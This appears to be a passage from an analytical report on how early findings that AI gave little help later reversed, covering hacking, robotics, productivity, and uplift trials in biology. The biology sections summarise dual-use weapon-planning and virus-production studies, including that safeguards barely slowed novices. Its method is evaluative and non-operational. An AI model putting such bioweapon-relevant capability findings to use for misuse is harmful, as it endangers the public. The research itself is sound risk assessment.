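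AI's weak record in medicine is due partly to limited capability and partly to delay. On the evidence so far, AI hasn't become clearly better at predicting which drugs will work. But the drugs that have finished Phase 2 came from AI that is now several years old. Insilico says it took about 18 months, instead of the usual four to six years, to go from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for safety tests. Even so, Phase 3 alone takes one to four years. No molecule designed with a 2026 model has had time to succeed or fail in a late trial, so the lack of an approved AI-discovered drug as of October 2026 is weak evidence about current models.

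Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, but object to ending the discussion there. They ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. That would shorten the delay, though someone would still have to show that the simulated tests predict what happens in patients.

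### General-purpose robots

Factory robots repeat movements that engineers have planned in advance, while a general-purpose robot is meant to handle unfamiliar objects and rooms. It runs on a policy, an AI model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Robot policies still perform poorly. In April 2026, *RoboLab* (2026) found low overall success in simulation, and lower success on longer tasks. In September, *X2Real* (2026) tested four policies in simulation. All four did worse in unfamiliar conditions than in conditions like those of their training, and the success rate of one fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. In October, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reported that none of five policies succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task without extra training. The policies differed in design but tended to fail in the same ways, which suggests a shared problem rather than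 a flaw in one model.

The lowest scores came in November from *MESA* (2026). Three related policies, trained on real robots and run in a simulator they had not been trained in, completed 0.60%, 0.23% and 1.77% of intermediate subtasks. The move to a simulator may explain some of this failure, and *MESA* warns that the experiment doesn't establish how the policies would perform in the real world.

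These four tests use different tasks, so they don't form a trend, and seven months is too short to call a weakness lasting. Like other low benchmark scores, these can also hide progress on individual steps. In *X2Real*, a policy called DreamZero completed only 4.85% of tasks under familiar conditions, but its average score for partial progress was 34.2. *RoboLab* also found that policies often got through much of a task and failed near the end. Similarly, hacking agents in 2025 could do many steps of an attack but not a whole one. Robotics scores could rise as suddenly as hacking scores did if policies become somewhat more reliable at each step.

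Another possibility is that general language models will learn to control robots. *MESA* tested this with GPT-6.1 Sol on a simulated two-armed robot, giving it camera images and readings from the arms. The model's responses typically took 13 times as long as the robot's movements. A simulator can pause while the model works out what to do next, but a real robot could drop a slippery object during the wait.

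Current robot control policies fail at the task itself, within minutes, in tests that anyone with enough computing power can repeat. Their weakness therefore has little to do with delay, unlike the shortage of approved medicines.

### Elections and the economy

People often cite elections and national productivity as areas where AI was supposed to have large effects and didn't. Neither is a good example, because AI's effect on them is so hard to measure.

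There is no second electorate that voted without AI to compare an election against. Researchers can run experiments on persuasion, but an effect they can detect in an experiment may be too small to detect in an election. Suppose 5% of voters talk to a chatbot, and doing so changes the votes of 3% of them. A good experiment could detect the 3%, but the effect on the election would be 0.15% of votes, which nobody could separate from the effects of everything else in the campaign. Claims that AI did or didn't change an election are therefore usually judgements and don't meet the rule for inclusion.

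With productivity, economists can at least look for a change in national statistics. As a first approximation,

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's costs that AI affects × saving on those costs.

If AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy by a quarter, the economy becomes about 1.25% more productive. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of booms, recessions and later corrections to the data.

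How to interpret a null result in the national statistics depends on how large an effect was expected. In the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year. These figures are model outputs based on assumptions about AI, not measurements of its effects. But they suggest that a null result could soon rule out the extreme scenario, while hardly distinguishing the modest one from no effect.

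A small economic effect is also compatible with very capable models. Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and fit it into everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

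Weak productivity figures are a poor guide to how much a capable model could help someone misuse it. Hospitals and banks have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and change how they work before they benefit much from a new model, while a criminal working alone faces far fewer of these obstacles.

### Do checkable answers explain the fast reversals?

A popular explanation for the difference between fields is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, each attempt takes little time and money, and the work is digital. This makes sense because a model can try a problem thousands of times during training and learn from the attempts that pass the check. In use, an agent can test its own work and try again if it fails.

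If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 5% chance per attempt, twenty attempts produce at least one success 64% of the time, and a hundred do so more than 99% of the time. But this helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Someone who has to pick one of the hundred at random still has only a 5% chance of picking a success.

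The cost of each attempt matters just as much. The agent used to retest RAND's hacking challenges solved the whole set for less than $20. Santoro puts the average cost of a Phase 2 trial at about $13 million, so twenty trials to find a drug that works would cost about $260 million.

| Field | Can a computer check the answer? | Are attempts cheap? | Is the work digital? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
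| Hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast reversal |
| Mathematics with definite answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast reversal |
| Forecasting | Only after the event | Yes | Yes | Fast reversal |
| Freelance projects | Mostly not; people judge them | Yes | Yes | Fast reversal |
| Reading mammograms | Only after follow-up | Yes, on old images | Yes | Reversal after 19 years |
| Robots in simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still weak |
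| Medicines in Phase 2 | Only after a trial | No | No | No clear change |

The explanation fits the top and bottom rows of the table well, but the rows in between less well. All the fast reversals were in digital work where attempts are cheap, and medicine, which has the least favourable conditions, has no clear reversal.

Freelance work is the main counterexample to the idea that models improve only where answers can be checked automatically. People have to judge the finished projects, yet scores rose sharply within about a year. METR's tests of whether models can design useful evaluations also relied on human judgement, and models improved on those too. In such work, an agent may get some of the benefit of automatic checks by checking parts of the work, such as whether a file opens or a drawing has the dimensions the client asked for.

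Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly at tasks with easily verified answers, but see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes a test in which agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This supports the claim that there is a gap, but doesn't show that it is growing, because the test was run only once and a verdict of acceptance or rejection doesn't show how close a paper came to being accepted. Under the rule for inclusion, open-ended research can't be added to the list until the group repeats the test with newer models, as it plans to.

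Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google gives more direct evidence on whether the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's models could complete increased, but much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied. If those extrapolations are roughly right, AI could be improving quickly at open-ended work while still falling further behind its own results on checkable tasks.

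Mammography and simulated robots are counterexamples of the opposite sort, where progress was slower than the conditions should have allowed. Good conditions help little until someone has a method that can use them. Clinics had large numbers of old mammograms and eventually knew which women had developed cancer, so developers had a ready supply of examples for training software. The reversal still took nearly two decades, in part because the older software couldn't learn much from the images.

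The robot policies in the *MESA* experiment may have made little use of the good conditions a simulator offers. A simulator can run huge numbers of attempts and score them automatically, but these policies had learned from real robots, where each attempt takes time and equipment, and had no practice in the simulator. The automatic score also has to measure the same thing as the real task. A policy can learn to succeed in a simulator and then fail on a real table, where objects slip and bend in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce.

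AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a subject doesn't have to start out digital for AI to help. Working out one protein's shape could take a researcher years in a laboratory. According to a Transformer article on AI and cancer, DeepMind could train on a huge public database of shapes that biologists had already measured, and scientists had established ways of checking the predictions. In 2021 DeepMind released a predicted structure for every protein in the human body, when about 50 years of laboratory work had covered roughly half of them. No comparable database of measurements exists for how cancers develop in living patients.

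The pattern in the table may also partly reflect which abilities are easiest to test. Tests that a computer can score are easy to build and to repeat with every new model, so people notice reversals on them within weeks. Testing open-ended work requires paying experts to judge it, and testing a medicine requires a trial. Even if AI improved equally fast at everything, people would notice the change first in hacking and mathematics.

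## How long the reversals took

According to the argument about biology, later models will probably reverse the weak results "soon". Past cases give some idea of how soon, but the estimate depends on which dates one compares.

### Measuring from one model to the next

RAND published its trial of people hacking with chatbots on May 28, 2026, and its retest with an agent on June 25. Judging only by these dates, AI seems to have gone from being little use to solving everything in four weeks.

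It makes more sense to measure the lag between model releases, from the newest model tested in a null result to the first model shown to succeed. The newest models in Aguirre and colleagues' trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models Sperisen and colleagues used in the retest, was available by February 5, 2026, when the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for it. That is 182 days after GPT-5's release, a lag of about six months.

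Publication dates are misleading because some studies take much longer to appear than others. METR's trial of programmers ran from February to June 2025 and was out by July 12, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it (2025). Wilson's analysis of the spring 2026 forecasting contest, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), appeared four and a half months after the contest closed. RAND's trial came out 294 days after GPT-5's release, when a model that could solve every challenge had been available for nearly four months. The trial was still good evidence about the chatbots of August 2025, but it was already out of date as a guide to what AI could do.

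A delay of that length is common. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies from the year to July 2026 and found that the newest model tested was typically 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Iacono picked the studies for variety, not at random, so the figures may not hold for the whole field. Only three of the 40 studies clearly reran any of their tests on a successor model.

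Randomised trials in medicine are further behind. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The researchers attribute this more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But there were only 22 such trials, and the comparison can't really separate the two causes. A trial that started in 2023 with the latest ChatGPT and came out in 2025 would count as having chosen a discontinued model, even though it was current when the trial began.

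Some researchers do start with weak models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in thousands of papers with the best one publicly available at the time of each test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's index of AI ability, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't include test dates, so the dates used are largely estimates. Among the 746 papers that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

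A null result from an old model makes the lag look longer than it was. If researchers test a 2024 model in 2026 and another group then succeeds with a 2026 model, the lag between the models is two years, even though a model that could do the task may have existed for most of that time.

Iacono suggests that new models most affect claims about what AI can or can't do, while findings about people and institutions often last longer. RAND's finding that AI mainly helped beginners get started could outlast its finding that nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, because the first is partly about how beginners learn.

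### The lags, case by case

The table applies the same definition to the cases from hacking, programming and the other fields. For benchmarks with percentage scores, a model counts as succeeding if it scores at least 10%, an arbitrary threshold. "At most" means that an earlier model might also have succeeded.

| Case | Newest model in the weak result | First model shown to succeed | Kind of reversal | Lag |
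|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's hacking challenges | August 2025 | February 2026 | From people with chatbots to AI alone | At most 6 months |
| Llama attacking a server alone | July 2024 | February 2026 | New test | At most 19 months |
| The Last Ones test network | February 2026 | April 2026 | Same test | About 2 months |
| Zero Energy test network | July 2026 | By November 2026 | Same test | At most 4 months |
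| Forecasting against professionals | April 2025 | By April 2026 | Same contest, new questions | At most 12 months |
| Freelance projects | September 2025 | June 2026 | Same test | At most 9 months |
| Research-level mathematics | October 2024 | August 2025 | Harder set of problems | At most 10 months |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | March 2023 | March 2023 | New test, same model | None |
| Reading mammograms | Study from 2007 | Study from 2026 | New test, new kind of software | About 19 years between publications |
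| People hacking with chatbots | July 2024 | None by August 2025 | None yet | At least 12 months |
| Experienced programmers with AI | February 2025 | Unclear | Similar trial, distorted by refusals | Unknown |
| Medicines in Phase 2 | Several years ago | None | None yet | Unknown |
| General-purpose robots | 2026 | None | None yet | Too early to say |

RAND's six months is an upper bound because Sperisen and colleagues tested only the 4.6 models. Models from the autumn of 2025 might have managed the same challenges, since scores on Irregular's hard private tasks rose sharply over those months. The lag could even be zero, because nobody ran GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 as agents on RAND's challenges. Agent software can matter a great deal. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy nearly doubled when it ran in Claude Code.

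Testing a series of models gives a better date, because researchers can place the first success between two neighbouring releases. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two simulated networks. But scores kept rising as AISI let the models use more computing power, so even a date found this way depends partly on how much computing power the models are allowed.

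Frequent testing also shortens the measured lag. If researchers test every new model, the last failure always comes just before the first success. The lag for The Last Ones is two months because AISI had recently tested a model from February 2026. It would be 20 months if counted from the oldest of the seven models. The lag for forecasting is at most a year if counted from the mid-2025 contest, but up to 37 months if counted from GPT-4, whose forecasts were poor in 2023.

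How long a reversal took also depends on the threshold for success. In freelance work, AI took nine months to reach a success rate of 10% of projects and about 13 months to reach 40%. If the threshold is half the projects, the early finding hasn't reversed.

For the doctors, the lag is zero because a second trial found a benefit with the same model, GPT-4, on a different task. However, the two trials may have used different versions of it. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that GPT-4 came in several versions, and that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

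Despite these problems, the table supports the claim that reversals come within a year or two when AI does digital work alone. In all seven such cases, the reversal took at most 19 months, and in six it took at most a year.

The lag before a reversal had no typical length when AI was helping a person. It was zero for the doctors, at least a year for people hacking with chatbots, and unknown for programmers. RAND's six-month lag ended with an AI agent doing the work, so it is a poor forecast for a laboratory trial in biology, which measures how much AI helps a person.

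### Counting the fields that have not reversed

A median time to reversal calculated only from fields that have reversed is too short, because it leaves out the fields that have not reversed yet. Those fields are censored cases, meaning that only a minimum time to reversal is known.

Suppose researchers follow ten fields after an early null result. Six reverse, after 6, 9, 12, 15, 24 and 60 months. The other four have not reversed after 36 months, when the researchers stop following them. The median time to reversal among the six is 13.5 months.

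The Kaplan-Meier method also uses the four that are still waiting. Medical researchers developed much of its use to estimate how long patients survive, as Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*. Here, a field "survives" as long as its null result stands. At each reversal, the calculation is

new share unreversed = old share unreversed × (1 − *d* ÷ *n*),

where *d* is the number of fields that reverse at that moment and *n* is the number that researchers were still following, unreversed, just before it.

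| Months | Fields still waiting | What happens | Calculation | Share unreversed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | One reverses | 1 × 9/10 | 90% |
| 9 | 9 | One reverses | 0.9 × 8/9 | 80% |
| 12 | 8 | One reverses | 0.8 × 7/8 | 70% |
| 15 | 7 | One reverses | 0.7 × 6/7 | 60% |
| 24 | 6 | One reverses | 0.6 × 5/6 | 50% |
| 36 | 5 | Four leave unreversed | No change | 50% |
| 60 | 1 | One reverses | 0.5 × 0/1 | 0% |

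The median is the time at which the share first reaches 50%, which is 24 months, not 13.5. The share then stays at exactly 50% until month 60, so one more unreversed field would have moved the median to 60 months. The final drop to zero depends on a single field and provides almost no evidence about fields in general.

In this example, simple counting would give the same median, because the four fields left only after half of the ten had reversed. The method matters more when fields leave early. Suppose the researchers had stopped following the same four after 10 months. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains that a censored case counts among those at risk until it leaves, so the four would count at 6 and 9 months, but only four other fields would remain at 12. The share of fields not yet reversed would then fall from 80% to 60% at 12 months and to 40% at 15, making the median 15 months.

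The estimate has dropped from 24 months to 15, although the fields are the same. The method has no data on the four missing fields after month 10, so it assumes they would have reversed at the same rate as the others. Clark and colleagues warn that the standard methods are valid only if leaving is unrelated to what would have happened next.

That condition often fails in AI research, which can make the estimated lag too short or too long. It is too short if researchers stop testing a field because nobody expects progress there. But METR's trial lost programmers because AI had become too useful for them to give up, so their departure was a sign that the result had probably changed.

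A field also counts as unreversed only up to the newest model tested in it. If nobody repeats a trial for two years, that gap isn't evidence that AI still gives little help, because a model might have succeeded at any time since the trial. For hands-on biology, the waiting time therefore runs only to the newest model that has failed in a later laboratory trial, not to today's date.

RAND's retest has the opposite problem, because the first newer models tested had already succeeded. Clark and colleagues call this left censoring, and the version of the method shown here can't handle it. A median from the real table wouldn't be trustworthy, because the table has many upper bounds and few cases, most of which were chosen because they reversed.

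### Are the lags getting shorter?

The reversals seem to be getting faster, judging by the table. Llama's failure in July 2024 took up to 19 months to reverse, while a July 2026 model's failure on Zero Energy took at most four months.

But the list can include recent null results only if they reversed quickly. In December 2026, a null result from a July 2026 model can be on the list only if it reversed within five months. Lags would therefore appear to shrink even if reversals were not getting faster. A fairer method would take all the null results from each year, including those still standing, and compare the share that reversed within 12 months.

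Another reason to expect shorter lags in software is that the length of task models can complete is doubling faster. Handling tasks eight times as long requires three doublings, which take 24 months at one doubling every eight months and about 11 months at one every 3.6 months.

This doesn't mean that lags in other fields will shrink as much. A measured lag includes the time until a capable model exists and the time until someone tests it, and both can differ greatly between fields. Retesting each of RAND's challenges took less than an hour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a new forecasting system can't appear on the main ForecastBench leaderboard until 50 days after submission, because the events it forecasts have to happen first. The laboratory trial in biology ran for eight weeks, after much longer preparation.

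Biology done on a computer is closer to software. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and over 17% with it. Researchers can give the same questions to people with a newer model as soon as it comes out, so a lag similar to those in software is plausible. A similar lag is much less certain for bench work, where a person still has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

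### Trials that can keep up with models

The newest models in both the biology trial and RAND's hacking trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But Hong and colleagues ran the biology trial from late June to late August 2025, so participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The trial's result therefore mostly reflects models released before August.

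Luca Righetti, a METR researcher who worked on the trial, argues in METR's account of the trial's lessons that companies can't fit such trials between finishing a model and releasing it, because they usually have only days or a few weeks. He proposes running trials separately from releases, about every six months, and using benchmarks to check each new model in between. If constant evidence was needed for a period, researchers could instead run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as models came out.

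Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding skilled staff, especially people who can manage the operation. The biology trial took four people more than a year, though later trials should be faster to set up. It cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to some biology benchmarks. He also says that most of the costs are fixed, so including another model is easy once the participants are in place. But splitting the same participants between two models would leave fewer people using each, and the trial was already too small to detect a moderate effect.

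Two trials a year would still leave decision-makers with old results unless publication became faster. The biology trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated almost six months later, February 18, 2026. If each trial ran for two months and took six more to publish, the newest model it started with would be at least eight months old when its results appeared and 14 months old when the next trial's results came out. RAND's reversal took at most six months, and one that fast would be over before the first results were public.

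Low statistical power adds another delay. Suppose a new model doubles the odds of success in the laboratory, and each trial has a 36% chance of detecting this, the figure Hong and colleagues calculated for their own trial. Researchers would run an average of 1.8 trials with null results before getting a significant one. At two trials a year, that would add about 11 months to the measured lag, even though AI had been helping all along. The delay would be shorter if later models helped more, since larger effects are easier to detect.

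Righetti's proposal also depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds a danger after its release. They can do this if people can use the model only through its developer, but not once people have downloaded it. Righetti accepts that the plan also fails if the possible harm between trials is too great, or if the wait is too long. He therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build.

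## What trials in biology have found

Researchers have run roughly a dozen trials of people doing biology with AI. Most took place entirely on a computer, with people answering questions or writing plans. Early trials of this kind had null results, but later ones found clear gains. The evidence on hands-on laboratory work comes from a few small pilots and the 2025 laboratory trial, all of which used models released by August 2025.

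### Attack plans in 2024

RAND published the first widely cited null result in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided 36 people into 12 teams and asked each team to plan a biological attack, with up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, four also had one language model, and four had the internet and a different model. Expert judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with the first model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The judges found major flaws in the plans.

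With only four teams per condition, a model would have had to move the average score by about 1.7 points to produce a significant result, assuming scores typically varied by one point among teams with the same tools. The teams also used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests.

OpenAI ran a larger test, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists' version would answer risky questions. Participants wrote answers about the stages of making and using a biological weapon, and graders marked these out of 10. With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness scores were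 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI concluded that none of these differences was statistically significant.

All four differences favoured GPT-4, and the trial couldn't have ruled out a useful effect. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), then with 25 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the gain of 0.88 would run from about −0.2 to +2.0.

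Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence at the end of 2024 in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They considered two routes to harm: chatbots that help people find information and make plans, and specialised AI tools that help design biological molecules. They found that much of the research on both was speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency, and that the available studies didn't show an immediate risk from the models of the time. That was a fair reading of the evidence, which was little more than two small null results. Their conclusion applied only to those models, and they called for better studies.

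### Later trials on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the clearest positive result with novices. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The eight sets of problems ranged from multiple-choice questions to work that required programming.

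The trial was smaller than that interval might suggest. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who could program, did the coding tasks, typically one each. Because the same ten people worked both ways, differences in talent don't affect the comparison, but how well the result applies to other novices depends on how typical those ten were. Participants also knew when they had AI, and a few found some of the questions posted online.

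The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that a large multiple of a small number is still small. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17% with AI, so they still got more than four in five answers wrong. That is a good reason not to call them competent, but many of the questions were very hard even for experts. On three of the four question sets with an expert score, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices often had much longer.

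The models alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. In the 2024 diagnosis trial, GPT-4 had similarly outscored the doctors, who gained little from having access to it. So a more practised user could probably get more than the novices' fourfold gain from the same models. Safeguards didn't hold the novices back much, since 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

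Anthropic's trials are closer to the earlier ones because participants write plans. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. In a test for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhDs wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it.

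The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. The ratio of 1.7 is lower than for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't mean that the newer model helped less, because the two trials used different people and tasks, and a group that scores 0.37 unaided can improve by a factor of at most 2.7. Even the best plans had flaws that made the graders doubt they would fully work.

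### What models know on their own

Tests of models alone show the same improvement, and researchers can repeat them with each new model. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, sometimes with photographs. They found that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored about 44%. METR notes that o3 did better than 94% of the experts. SecureBio later tested an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten all the experts.

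The comparison with experts has hit its ceiling, but the score is far from perfect, and newer benchmarks show where models remain weak. In one of these, *LabBench* (unrelated to the older LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave AI agents the information available at the time, and asked them what experiment to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

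The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They did better when given a one-sentence hint, so they apparently had the knowledge but didn't see that it applied. An experienced biologist can supply such a hint, but a novice usually can't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

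LabBench's scores are low partly because of its design. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily. They also marked answers against what the laboratory had decided, which may not always have been the only good choice.

AI companies have also begun testing AI on routine laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw results. It notes that benchmarks based on charts and images from published papers may leave out the ambiguous pictures and failed experiments that scientists see every day. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of another test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a laboratory workflow by itself. The workflow was simulated, so even a perfect score would be an in silico result.

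### Is this already a reversal?

In biology, the early finding that AI gave little help has been reversed for knowledge and planning. Two trials from 2024 found no significant benefit, and several later ones found clear benefits with newer models. This is the looser kind of reversal, because nobody seems to have rerun RAND's or OpenAI's exercise with a newer model. The 2024 trials were also small enough to miss a modest effect, so GPT-4 may already have helped people somewhat. But newer models have improved on the same test, the Virology Capabilities Test, so better models are clearly part of the explanation.

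The lag was at most 26 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4's in May 2025. That is longer than the lags in hacking, forecasting or freelance work, although few people ran such trials in between.

In 2024, RAND's judges found major flaws in every team's plan, and Anthropic's graders have since found flaws in even the best plans by experts using Mythos Preview. AI has made plans better, but graders in these trials have not yet seen one they expected to work. The trials also didn't test whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

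### A pilot with ten people

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran one of the first hands-on trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

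On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A chemical test then did not detect the protein in one sample from each group, leaving three and two confirmed successes.

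The pilot could hardly have found a large effect because most people in the control group eventually managed the task. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting a prompt, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers say that the results are consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to establish it.

The researchers' observations of how people used the models are more informative than the totals. They first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, expecting novices to prefer it to text. People found it distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix that problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

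### 153 novices over eight weeks

Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial at the nonprofit Active Site in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The novices came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

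The tasks covered skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and a harmless virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring genetic material. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

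The trial took precautions that many uplift trials don't. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The models' filters against dangerous biology questions were off, so refusals were less likely to hide an effect. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in. Only four people in the internet group admitted to using AI during the trial, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

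Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, AI would have come out ahead. Success on the individual tasks was more common:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
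| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full analysis. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time.

The claim in some summaries that AI significantly improved success at growing cells comes from a second analysis, which covered only the 128 people who met the attendance rule. In that group, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). The paper's discussion section blurs the distinction between the two analyses by stating that AI did improve performance on this task.

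The P value of 0.025 warrants caution for several reasons. Leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, although here they lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12. Hong and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and so reaches significance more easily. A two-sided test would roughly double both P values. They also tested four tasks without adjusting for multiple tests. Four independent tests of a useless tool would produce at least one P value below 0.05 up to 19% of the time.

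The AI group also succeeded with cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts, which again suggests some benefit. The four tasks after the warm-up had 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because when more people start a task, more will usually reach its later steps. It does suggest that AI helped people get started, as it did in RAND's hacking trial.

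Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it helped less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Among participants with AI, those who used it more or sent it more pictures didn't succeed more often at growing cells.

### Which effects the trial excludes

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after the trial, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%.

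This makes a gain of more than 2.6 times very unlikely for these models and novices. The fourfold gain on computer-based questions therefore didn't carry over to a typical laboratory task. But a 50% gain, a doubling and a small loss are all well inside the interval.

The ratio of success with AI to success without it also depends on how hard the task is. Since 55% of people could grow cells without AI, perfect help could have multiplied the success rate by at most 1.8. The rate could have quadrupled only on the three harder tasks, where the results are least precise because so few people succeeded.

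Success on the three tasks was linked, so the 1.42 also cannot be multiplied across them to predict that nearly three times as many people would finish all three. Only people who had succeeded with cells could try to produce the virus, so finishing everything meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at those two were unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual shares were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the same few able people tended to succeed at both. The statistical model's estimate for the whole core sequence was that 1.32 times as many people would finish with AI as with the internet alone, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

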